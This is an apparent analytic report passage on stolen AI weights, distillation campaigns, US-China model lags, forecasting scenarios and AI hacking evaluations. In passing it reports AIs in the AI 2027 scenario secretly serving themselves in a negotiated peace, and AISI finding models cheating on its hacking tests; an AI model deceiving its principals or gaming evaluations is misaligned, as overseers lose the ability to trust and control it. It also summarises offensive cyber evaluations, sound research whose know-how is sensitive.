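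Methods are also harder to protect than weights, since an employee can reveal one in a conversation or a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways of obtaining them, and the experts they consulted thought human spying and careless staff were serious risks with every class of attacker. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest levels of security, this means isolated offices and limits on whom researchers may talk to and where they may travel. Such rules could slow the leader's own research, so a company might delay theft but make less progress in the time it gains.

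Distillation copies only some of a model's ability, and it normally cannot begin until the leader gives someone access to the model. A spy can steal a model's weights before the public knows the model exists.

### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, three leading American developers reported in February 2026 that others were extracting their models' abilities on an industrial scale. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

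Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the most detailed public accusation of distillation. It says three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

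| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

Some of the questions were meant to produce good answers to copy. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, or to grade answers so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, copying by distillation starts almost as soon as a model is released.

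Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data that matched particular employees, and reports from other firms. Its account needs independent confirmation because it did not publish these records, competes with the accused companies, and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. OpenAI's separate complaint does make the part about DeepSeek more credible.

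None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. DeepSeek had denied a similar charge in September 2025, when its researchers told reviewers at *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web training data might have included some AI-written text. That denial was about a model from January 2025, so it does not cover Anthropic's later claims.

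Even if every detail is correct, the effect on Chinese progress is uncertain. If each of the 16.5 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 33 billion, less than half a percent of the ten trillion or more used in a large model's initial training. Distillation on this scale could not replace that training, but a small number of well-chosen examples can be very useful afterwards, when developers teach a model to reason or write code. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, too few to be an obvious explanation for its success unless it got much more data from OpenAI or elsewhere.

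Anthropic claims that the accused companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. Two senior American officials called distillation "stealing" in the argument that followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' skill.

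### How quickly rivals match released models

Most of the leading Chinese models of 2026 are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Researchers can therefore estimate how far behind Chinese developers are by comparing these models with closed American ones, whose weights are secret.

Epoch AI finds that from January to May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI measures each day's lag by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It resamples the test scores many times and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This threshold favors the open model, and the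 lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch AI previously found a three-month lag for January 2023 to October 2025.

This is a calendar lag, and it can be much shorter than the time taken to match a particular model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, just above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. If GPT-5 remained the best closed model until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, the stricter version of Epoch's method would put the lag at five months, because it counts from when the frontier passes a level rather than when the frontier first reaches it. A leader racing to use GPT-5 before anyone had an equal would have had more than eight months.

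Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have published comparisons between model releases.

| Tester and subject | Chinese model | Comparable American model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
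| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by half a year. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier. CAISI found a lag of eight months, using tests it chose before seeing the results, including some that are not public. V4 Pro came close to the best American models on well-known science and mathematics questions, but on a private programming test it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably the better guide. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 has about 14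 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, which means it has about a 93% chance on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model when it came out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month figure comes from long attacks on a simulated company network, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because there were fewer tests. AISI also warns that the narrower gap may not last, because in April 2026 two American models, newer than those GLM-5.2 had matched, made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen.

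In July, Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at designing the visible parts of websites, in rankings from the testing company Arena. Its general text ranking was above that of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found it far behind on hacking. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In tests on 41 real software flaws, it never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this unevenness. This is conjecture, but it is plausible because a follower can only copy what it thought to ask about.

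By October, open models were still behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. This figure comes from different tests from those in AISI's study, so it does not show that the lag has grown since then.

### Models that only the leader can use

All these studies measure released models, but the leader's window begins when it has the model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it internally until April, and then releases it. If a rival matches it in August, the measured lag is four months, but the company has had the model for seven. Epoch AI notes that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading developers do not always release their most capable models.

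Rivals can also keep models to themselves. If both sides wait three months before a release, the measured lag is still correct. But the leader has an additional reason to wait, because its release gives the follower a model to distil. Without that help, the follower's lag could be longer than any observed so far. Keeping a model private doesn't protect it from spies, and could even encourage them to steal the weights, since they have no other way to get the model's abilities.

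### Which clock runs out first

If theft has a constant chance of happening each month, with an average lag of *L* months, and the rival would otherwise catch up after *R* months, the leader's average window is

*L*(1 − e^(−*R*/*L*)).

The table uses the two average theft lags from the earlier leakage calculations. Four and eight months are the ends of the observed range for released models. Eighteen months is only an illustrative figure for a model that the leader keeps private.

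| Rival's catch-up without theft | Average window, 6-month theft lag | Average window, 12-month theft lag | Window with no theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.9 months | 3.4 months | 4 months |
| 8 months | 4.4 months | 5.8 months | 8 months |
| 18 months | 5.7 months | 9.3 months | 18 months |

If theft takes six months on average and rivals would catch up on their own in four, doubling the theft lag extends the lead by an average of two weeks, and perfect security extends it by about a month. Theft is not the main limit on such a lead, although there is still nearly an even chance that it happens before rivals catch up. If rivals would need eighteen months, doubling the theft lag adds more than three and a half months, and perfect security triples the lead.

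The observed catch-up times may include the effects of distillation, hiring and stolen methods, so Chinese companies might take longer to catch up alone. If American companies blocked those routes, *R* would grow and the security of the weights would matter more. Security would also matter more if the leader's research accelerated faster than the follower's, because the follower might then take far longer than eight months to reach the same level by itself, and a copy of the weights would save it all of that time.

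## Scenarios of stolen weights: whether the thief reaches parity

A thief that copies the leader's best model has the same AI as the leader for a short time. No such theft has been confirmed, so it is hard to learn from experience whether the thief could then keep up. Some forecasters have instead written scenarios, invented histories in which each event has to follow from the ones before. A scenario can test whether assumptions fit together, such as whether a country with half the leader's chips could plausibly stay within two months of it, but because the writers choose the assumptions, it can't show how likely the outcome is. In the best-known scenario of stolen weights, the thief gets close to the leader but never catches up, mainly because it has fewer chips.

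### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind, and the Chinese government begins to centralize the country's AI research around it. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China has to choose between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal.

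In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027, which triples the speed of its research on algorithms, and China steals the weights in February. DeepCent's copy runs inefficiently at first because its chips are older, of mixed types and harder to connect. But Agent-2 is good at fixing such problems, and according to a footnote, DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans "within a month or so". DeepCent is therefore only one or two months behind OpenBrain in making good use of Agent-2, but by March OpenBrain has Agent-3.

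Dean, one of the co-authors, estimated how many times faster each company's algorithmic research goes than it would without AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

The theft lets DeepCent keep up through the spring, but afterwards OpenBrain pulls away. Sabotage explains part of the gap in December. Dean assumes that American cyberattacks cut DeepCent's figure for that month by 40% and Chinese ones cut OpenBrain's by 5%. Without these attacks, OpenBrain's figure would be about three times DeepCent's. The first row looks reasonable so far. In the scenario, doubling the pace of algorithmic research raises the overall pace of AI progress by half, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was slightly higher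 than that.

By August, DeepCent is two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's pace. A rough check shows these claims are consistent. OpenBrain's speed-up is 3 in February, 4 in March, 5 in April and 10 in June. If we assume 7 for May and 16 for July, OpenBrain makes 45 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress from February through July. If DeepCent starts from OpenBrain's February level and does research at half its pace from March, it makes 21 months' worth. OpenBrain passed that point in early June, a little under two months before August.

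The same check explains why descriptions of the outcome differ. *Introducing AI 2027*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post announcing the scenario, describes China as maintaining "near-parity". The lag is only two months, but the capability gap equals two years of algorithmic progress at the old pace.

China does not steal a second model. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres, so a theft like the first would take more than three months. OpenBrain is advancing so quickly that summer that the copy would be obsolete by the time it arrived. Restricting bandwidth would protect a smaller model less well, because it could be copied out sooner.

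America doesn't win in the ending of "AI 2027" where the race continues. OpenBrain has superintelligence by December 2027, with DeepCent about three months behind. Both countries spend 2028 building robot factories and weapons, and by the time America has its new weapons, China has its own. In 2029 their AIs negotiate a peace that secretly serves the AIs. But neither government's AI is loyal to it, so the scenario is weak evidence about what a country with an obedient superintelligence could do in three months.

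### The same model on fewer chips

DeepCent falls behind mainly because it has less compute. If the leader and the thief use the same model but the leader has five times the compute, the leader can run five times as many copies. Its research would be only about 2.2 (√5) times as fast, however, if the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes.

More generally, a leader with *k* times the compute moves *k*^α times as fast, where the exponent α measures how much compute matters. If both start level and keep a steady pace, then after *t* months the thief is behind by

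*t*(1 − *k*^(−α)) months.

The table gives the leader's pace relative to the thief's, followed by how far behind the thief is after a year.

| Leader's compute relative to the thief's | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 (square root) | α = 1 (proportional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same pace, no lag | Same pace, no lag | Same pace, no lag |
| 1.5 times | 1.1 times, 1.2 months | 1.2 times, 2.2 months | 1.5 times, 4 months |
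| 2 times | 1.2 times, 1.9 months | 1.4 times, 3.5 months | 2 times, 6 months |
| 5 times | 1.5 times, 4 months | 2.2 times, 6.6 months | 5 times, 9.6 months |
| 16 times | 2 times, 6 months | 4 times, 9 months | 16 times, 11.3 months |

A single theft brings lasting parity only if the two sides have about the same compute, or if compute hardly matters. Otherwise the thief catches up only temporarily. Under the square-root rule, a leader with five times the compute that loses a six-month lead regains it in eleven months. A leader with 1.5 times the compute needs nearly three years. Further thefts or steady leakage would slow the recovery.

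Only the compute that each side uses for research counts here. If the leader has five times as many chips but uses four-fifths of them to serve customers, a thief that puts all its chips into research can match it.

In *AI 2027*, the thief, DeepCent, has half of OpenBrain's compute. Under the square-root rule it should move at 71% of OpenBrain's pace, but in the scenario it moves at only 50%. *AI 2027* attributes the gap between the two companies mainly to DeepCent's shortage of compute. Under the square-root rule, a good part of that gap would have to come from OpenBrain's newer model and better chips.

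### Why the authors expect America to stay ahead

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project defends its forecast that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects these shares to change little through 2027.

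The lead is smaller than a five-to-one advantage might suggest because American companies compete with each other for those chips. In the forecast, China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20, so the leader has only 1.5 to 2 times the thief's compute. Under the square-root rule, the thief would be two to three and a half months behind after a year, plus the month or two it needed to steal the model and get it running, which is close to the forecast.

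These shares may now overstate China's compute. If America has sixteen times China's compute, as 80,000 Hours estimates, and both countries still divide their chips as the AI Futures Project expects, the leading American project has about five or six times as much compute as the Chinese one. In *AI 2027*, the White House also considers taking over other companies' data centres, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%.

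One objection is that China has more talent, with four times America's population and twice as many doctorates produced in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replies that America attracts researchers from all over the world, and that even a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage would barely matter because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousandfold increase in talent makes progress only 25 times faster.

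That figure does not support the conclusion. If a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up research 25-fold, and each doubling helps equally, then a fourfold increase nearly doubles the pace, which more than makes up for having half the compute under the square-root rule. A better reply is that AI will eventually supply most of the talent. When AI researchers outnumber human ones a thousand to one, having four times as many humans makes little difference. The talent objection is therefore strongest before AI automates research, when stolen weights are also less useful.

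China can also build power stations faster than America, but a country only needs enough electricity to run the chips it has. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough through 2028. China has more trouble making chips. Huawei's chips are almost as good as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, but they depend on silicon wafers from the Taiwanese company TSMC. China's own manufacturer, SMIC, has lower yields and lacks the advanced lithography machines that only ASML makes. The AI Futures Project expects China to make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly, and by the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

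The replies about energy and chips therefore hold for only a few years. The AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if an intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, and in its later scenario superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments intervene.

### Exercises and polls

*AI 2027* draws on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises run by its team, in which players act as companies and governments and decide what each would do. It says the exercises forced the team to be concrete but does not present them as data, so they add no separate estimate of how often a thief would reach parity by stealing a model.

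Dean also polled participants at two AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model from an American company before 2030. At the second, held online in January 2025, about ten people estimated a 47% chance that the American government would find out within a month if a state stole such a model in 2027. Both groups were small, and people who choose to attend an AI security workshop may worry about theft more than most.

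The second estimate, which Dean raised to fit a world of rapid AI progress and government scrutiny, matters a great deal to the story. The Americans notice the theft immediately, so China gets only one model. If they had missed it, which the participants thought about as likely as not, DeepCent might also have taken Agent-3 and started again from close behind OpenBrain.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

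Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures that depend on American policy. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and restricts distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's and the lead is growing, so China cannot match them until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains more from its slightly weaker models than the United States does from its own, because it puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

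The long lead is arithmetically possible. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the square-root rule, China would then progress at 30% of the American pace. If it were six months behind in May 2026, when Anthropic published the paper, it would be about 20 months behind at the start of 2028.

But that calculation leaves out diffusion, which kept the lead below seven and a half months in the earlier example from Gan's model. A 12-month lead would require leakage to fall by at least 38%, and a 24-month lead by at least 69%. Restricting distillation would help, but hiring, publication and spying would continue.

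Anthropic says China keeps up through smuggled chips, data centres abroad, distillation, and the use of American models in Chinese research. It does not list stolen weights. The omission matters most in the first scenario, because a rival two years behind would gain far more from a theft than one three months behind. Stealing a six-month-old copy would erase most of a 24-month lead at once. China's shortage of chips would let the lead grow again, but more slowly than the theft had shrunk it.

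Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, since they would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer chips and less access to its models. Some of its evidence comes from other sources, including statements by Chinese executives that a lack of chips holds them back. But it gives no probabilities, and because it ties each future to one policy choice, it omits the possibility that America tightens its controls and China catches up anyway. It also does not claim that the longer lead would be decisive, and expects a contest with no definite end.

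### An agreement instead of a race

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. As Rodriguez and Cox of 80,000 Hours summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States makes only good choices in this scenario, while other countries follow their own incentives and sometimes try to thwart it.

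Such a deal would leave less of a lead to steal, because both countries would be holding back, but a secret project could start from a stolen copy of the best permitted model and ignore the agreed slowdown. If superintelligence is four years away at full speed and the agreement stretches this to fourteen, then under the square-root rule a secret project with only 8% of the compute of an unrestricted leader could reach it in the same fourteen years. Inspectors would need to be able to find hidden data centres well below that size.

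The AI Futures Project gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of victory, because it would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader replied that China might sign and cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow America down even if the secret project failed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed provisions for making all compute use visible to governments but no procedures for making decisions.

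The authors think the plan is unlikely to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give it a 3% to 15% chance, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. He objects that a scenario cannot stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. If the agreement did collapse while the two countries had similar models, they would be in much the same position as a leader and a thief just after a theft, and the country with more compute would start to pull ahead.

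## Capability thresholds and relative gaps as sources of advantage

A thief who copies the leader's model gains its capabilities but not the results of the leader's earlier use of it. If the leader's advantage comes from reaching some level of capability first, the leader may have used that capability before the theft. An advantage that comes from being far ahead can end as soon as the model is stolen, unless AI is improving so fast that even a recent copy is obsolete.

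### One level ahead or fifteen

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe these two possibilities with numbered levels of AI capability, starting from today's AI at level 1. They suggest that people who want to race imagine some level N at which AI defeats any weaker AI, even AI at level N − 1, so a lead of one level would be enough. But dominance might require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Very advanced AI could overpower a country that has only today's AI and still fail against one whose AI is a few levels behind.

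A decisive military advantage seems more likely to require a wide gap in AI capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who thought it unlikely, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that a state could quickly turn AI progress into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and a slightly better AI does not provide them.

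If a decisive advantage requires a wide gap, theft is a serious obstacle, because a state that can copy the leader's model whenever it falls too far behind will never be fifteen levels behind for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who do not regard this argument as conclusive, attach two conditions to it. The thief has to be skilled enough to use and improve the stolen model, although AI might supply some of the missing expertise. Companies also have to remain vulnerable to theft. AI may help them prevent it, but nobody knows yet whether AI will help defenders more than attackers.

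The size of the gap also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the levels are equal steps, and a thief that does no research of its own receives a six-month-old copy of the leader's model every six months. If the leader gains one level a month, the thief is six levels behind when a copy arrives and twelve behind just before the next one, so the gap never reaches fifteen. If the leader gains two and a half levels a month, each copy is already fifteen levels behind when it arrives.

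Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could open such a gap. They reply that very fast development makes humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state has the advantage. This risk is a good reason for a leader not to rush, but it does not show that the thief would keep up.

If a single level is decisive, however, the leader only has to act while it alone has that level.

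### Which advantages outlast a theft

Most real advantages combine a threshold with a gap. The table relies partly on judgement because nobody has tested most of these cases.

| Advantage | What it depends on | Once the rival runs the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws first | Threshold | Unused flaws lose value as the rival fixes them, but access already gained may last |
| Defending against known attacks | Threshold | Repairs last, but new attacks need new repairs |
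| Locating hidden forces | Threshold, if the leader can find nearly all of them | Locations are useful until the forces move or hide better |
| Persuasion | Gap, if both sides address the same people | The leader has to keep outdoing the rival, but a signed agreement may last |
| Weapons design | Threshold for the design, gap in production for military strength | The rival can design similar weapons but still has to build them |
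| Economic growth | Threshold for prosperity, gap for dominance | Wealth and factories remain, but the rival can grow faster too |

In every row, the leader loses the advantage of an ability once the rival has it too, but keeps the benefits of what it has already done with the model, such as repairing software or building a factory.

Defence against known attacks depends least on a lead. Engineers at AISI used several leading models to look for weaknesses in the institute's research platform, and every model found something worth fixing. They think almost any recent language model would be useful for this. A rival with the same model can also repair its own systems, but that does not undo the leader's repairs.

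Information about where forces are hidden goes out of date much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines easier to find, which could make a disarming strike more tempting. A leader that locates a submarine has to act before it moves or keep tracking it. A rival that stole the model could use it to study how the leader finds submarines and change how it hides its own.

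Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no such thing as a GDP race, and that if AI does not let the winner dominate, the losers may catch up in time. Because economic growth has no endpoint, a leader that wants economic dominance has to keep growing faster than its rival, which is harder if the rival steals its model.

### A hacking threshold that soon had company

The best evidence on a specific threshold comes from hacking. AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which an AI has to steal data from a protected database through a 32-step attack. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the AI starts without any passwords, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that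 the steps form nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. AISI later put the figure at 3 in 10. Either way, the results were too close to tell the two models apart with so few attempts. If both had a 30% chance of success on each attempt, each would succeed at most twice in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

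OpenAI matched Mythos Preview less than a month after its announcement, although Anthropic must have had the model for longer. OpenAI did this without stolen weights, so better security at Anthropic would not have preserved the lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. Within weeks, Anthropic had lost its lead at one capability threshold and become the first to reach another.

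A threshold like this can appear even when the underlying progress is smooth. Suppose each of the 32 steps has the same chance of success, independently of the others. At 90% per step, a model finishes the whole attack 3% of the time. That rises to 19% at 95% per step and 52% at 98%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a small improvement in reliability can turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that often does.

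Experts disagree about how smooth the progress was. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, denies that there was a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast, which proved largely correct, that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but it found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend. The two accounts could both be right, because they rely on different tests. AISI's figures are also uncertain for the best models it tested, because those models solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

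A thief would not need many chips to use this kind of ability. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, which would cost under $500 at RAND's figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for 2023 models. Newer models may be more expensive to run, but a state that could not afford a large research programme could probably still afford many attacks.

### What a simulated network leaves out

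Finishing The Last Ones does not show that a model can break into a well-defended organisation. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the test has no defensive software, nobody watching for intruders or trying to stop them, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

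These omissions might matter less than they appear to, because in AISI's test of its own platform, one basic commercial alert system flagged none of the AI agents' activity. But the engineers were looking for weaknesses, not carrying out a full attack, and a result from one basic product is weak evidence about the defences of a military network.

In May, AISI said it was developing harder simulations with active defences, but no post listed on its blog by late October announced results from one. AISI also reported in July finding models cheating in all of its hacking tests, another reason to be cautious about the scores. The evidence therefore supports a threshold for attacking neglected networks, but the capability level needed to disable a rival state's best-protected systems is still unknown.

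### A game in which defenders need a gap

The leader can use a new model's hacking ability to attack other people's software or to repair its own. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study what happens when both attackers and defenders have AI. In the game, an AI company moves first and can release a new model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers get it.

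A defender and an attacker compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks. Each side can try one step a week, and a better model makes most steps more likely to succeed. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, and can then do damage every week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users take another nine weeks to install the patch, however good the AI is. Meanwhile, the attacker can study the patch to discover the flaw it repairs.

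The chances of success in the game imply an average time for each side. For example, a step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. The table adds up these times for a single flaw and leaves out attacks that start from the patch.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Attacker is ready | Defender ships the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
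| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |

When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender gets much faster, but the attacker gets faster still. In the full game, the defender's loss falls only from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is a week's damage from one completely unpatched flaw. Attacks become about a quarter more frequent. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker is limited to Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides rather than the level they share.

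Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for Mythos Preview is to give defenders a 24-week head start. The paper compares this with Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to the model. Mozilla reportedly used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

The 24-week figure is much less certain than the benefit of some head start. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances of success from test results. They also had to choose the penalty for delaying a release. When they varied the estimated chances within their margins of error, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. They assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, though real defenders cannot, and they consider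 only one new generation of AI at a time.

For a leader worried about theft, the most important assumption is that the attacker cannot get the model before the company releases it. If the model had the same chance of being stolen each week and theft took six months on average, the attacker would have it within the 24 weeks about 60% of the time. The defender's average head start would shrink to about 16 weeks.

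An attacker depends much less on a capability gap. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready three weeks before the defender ships a patch, and when the defender has an older model, the attacker is ready six weeks before. A theft would therefore remove only part of the advantage of a leader that wants to attack, but it could remove the entire head start of a leader that wants to protect itself. This pattern does not hold at every capability level, since the first row of the table shows the defender shipping its patch first at GPT-4o's level.

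### When better tools favour defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, reach a different conclusion about shared progress. They ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, and they treat better tools as a form of investment. In their model of hacking, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

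*A*(1 − *D*/*N*),

as long as neither has found them all. The table shows this number for a system with 100 flaws. An attacker whose effort would be enough for more than 100 finds all of them.

| Flaws the defender finds | Attacker makes the same effort | Attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

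When both sides improve, the attacker benefits at first, because each side finds flaws that the other has missed. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws are left to miss. A lead likewise becomes more valuable at first and then less, until even a large one is useless for this kind of attack. An attacker that puts in twice the defender's effort gains 25 extra flaws when the defender has found half of them, but only one extra when the defender has found 90.

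This differs from *The Oracle's Gambit* because Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. Landolt and colleagues include the weeks spent writing, testing and installing patches, when a known flaw is still dangerous. The Landolt model probably describes the next few months better, but the older model could describe a more distant future in which AI finds nearly every flaw and repairs arrive quickly.

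It also assumes that programmers introduce no new flaws during the contest. If AI writes new software faster than AI can check it, the defender may never reach the bottom of the table. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the flaws found by different automated tools might overlap more than those found by different human experts, which would help defenders. This overlap could make a stolen model less useful for attacking its owner, because the thief would tend to find flaws the owner had already fixed.

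### Beyond software

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in its defensive line, and an invader can concentrate its forces there. If both armies grow, the invader benefits at first, but eventually the defender has enough troops to fill the whole front. An attacker's advantage disappears with scale if the defender can cover every possible point of attack well enough to stop an attack there.

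Missile defence probably does not meet that condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. If an attacker fires 100 missiles, about 10 get through, and if it fires 1,000, about 100 do. Enough interceptors packed closely together might stop them all, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that so many could fly that close without interfering with one another. They are less sure about drones, which can coordinate their movements and hover around a target.

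Persuasion fits neither model well. There is no fixed list of arguments for a defender to find and block, and people who are persuaded can change their minds again. The search for hidden forces partly reverses the roles of attacker and defender, because the attacker has to find every one of the forces. If the leader finds nine of its rival's ten submarines, the rival can still retaliate with the tenth.

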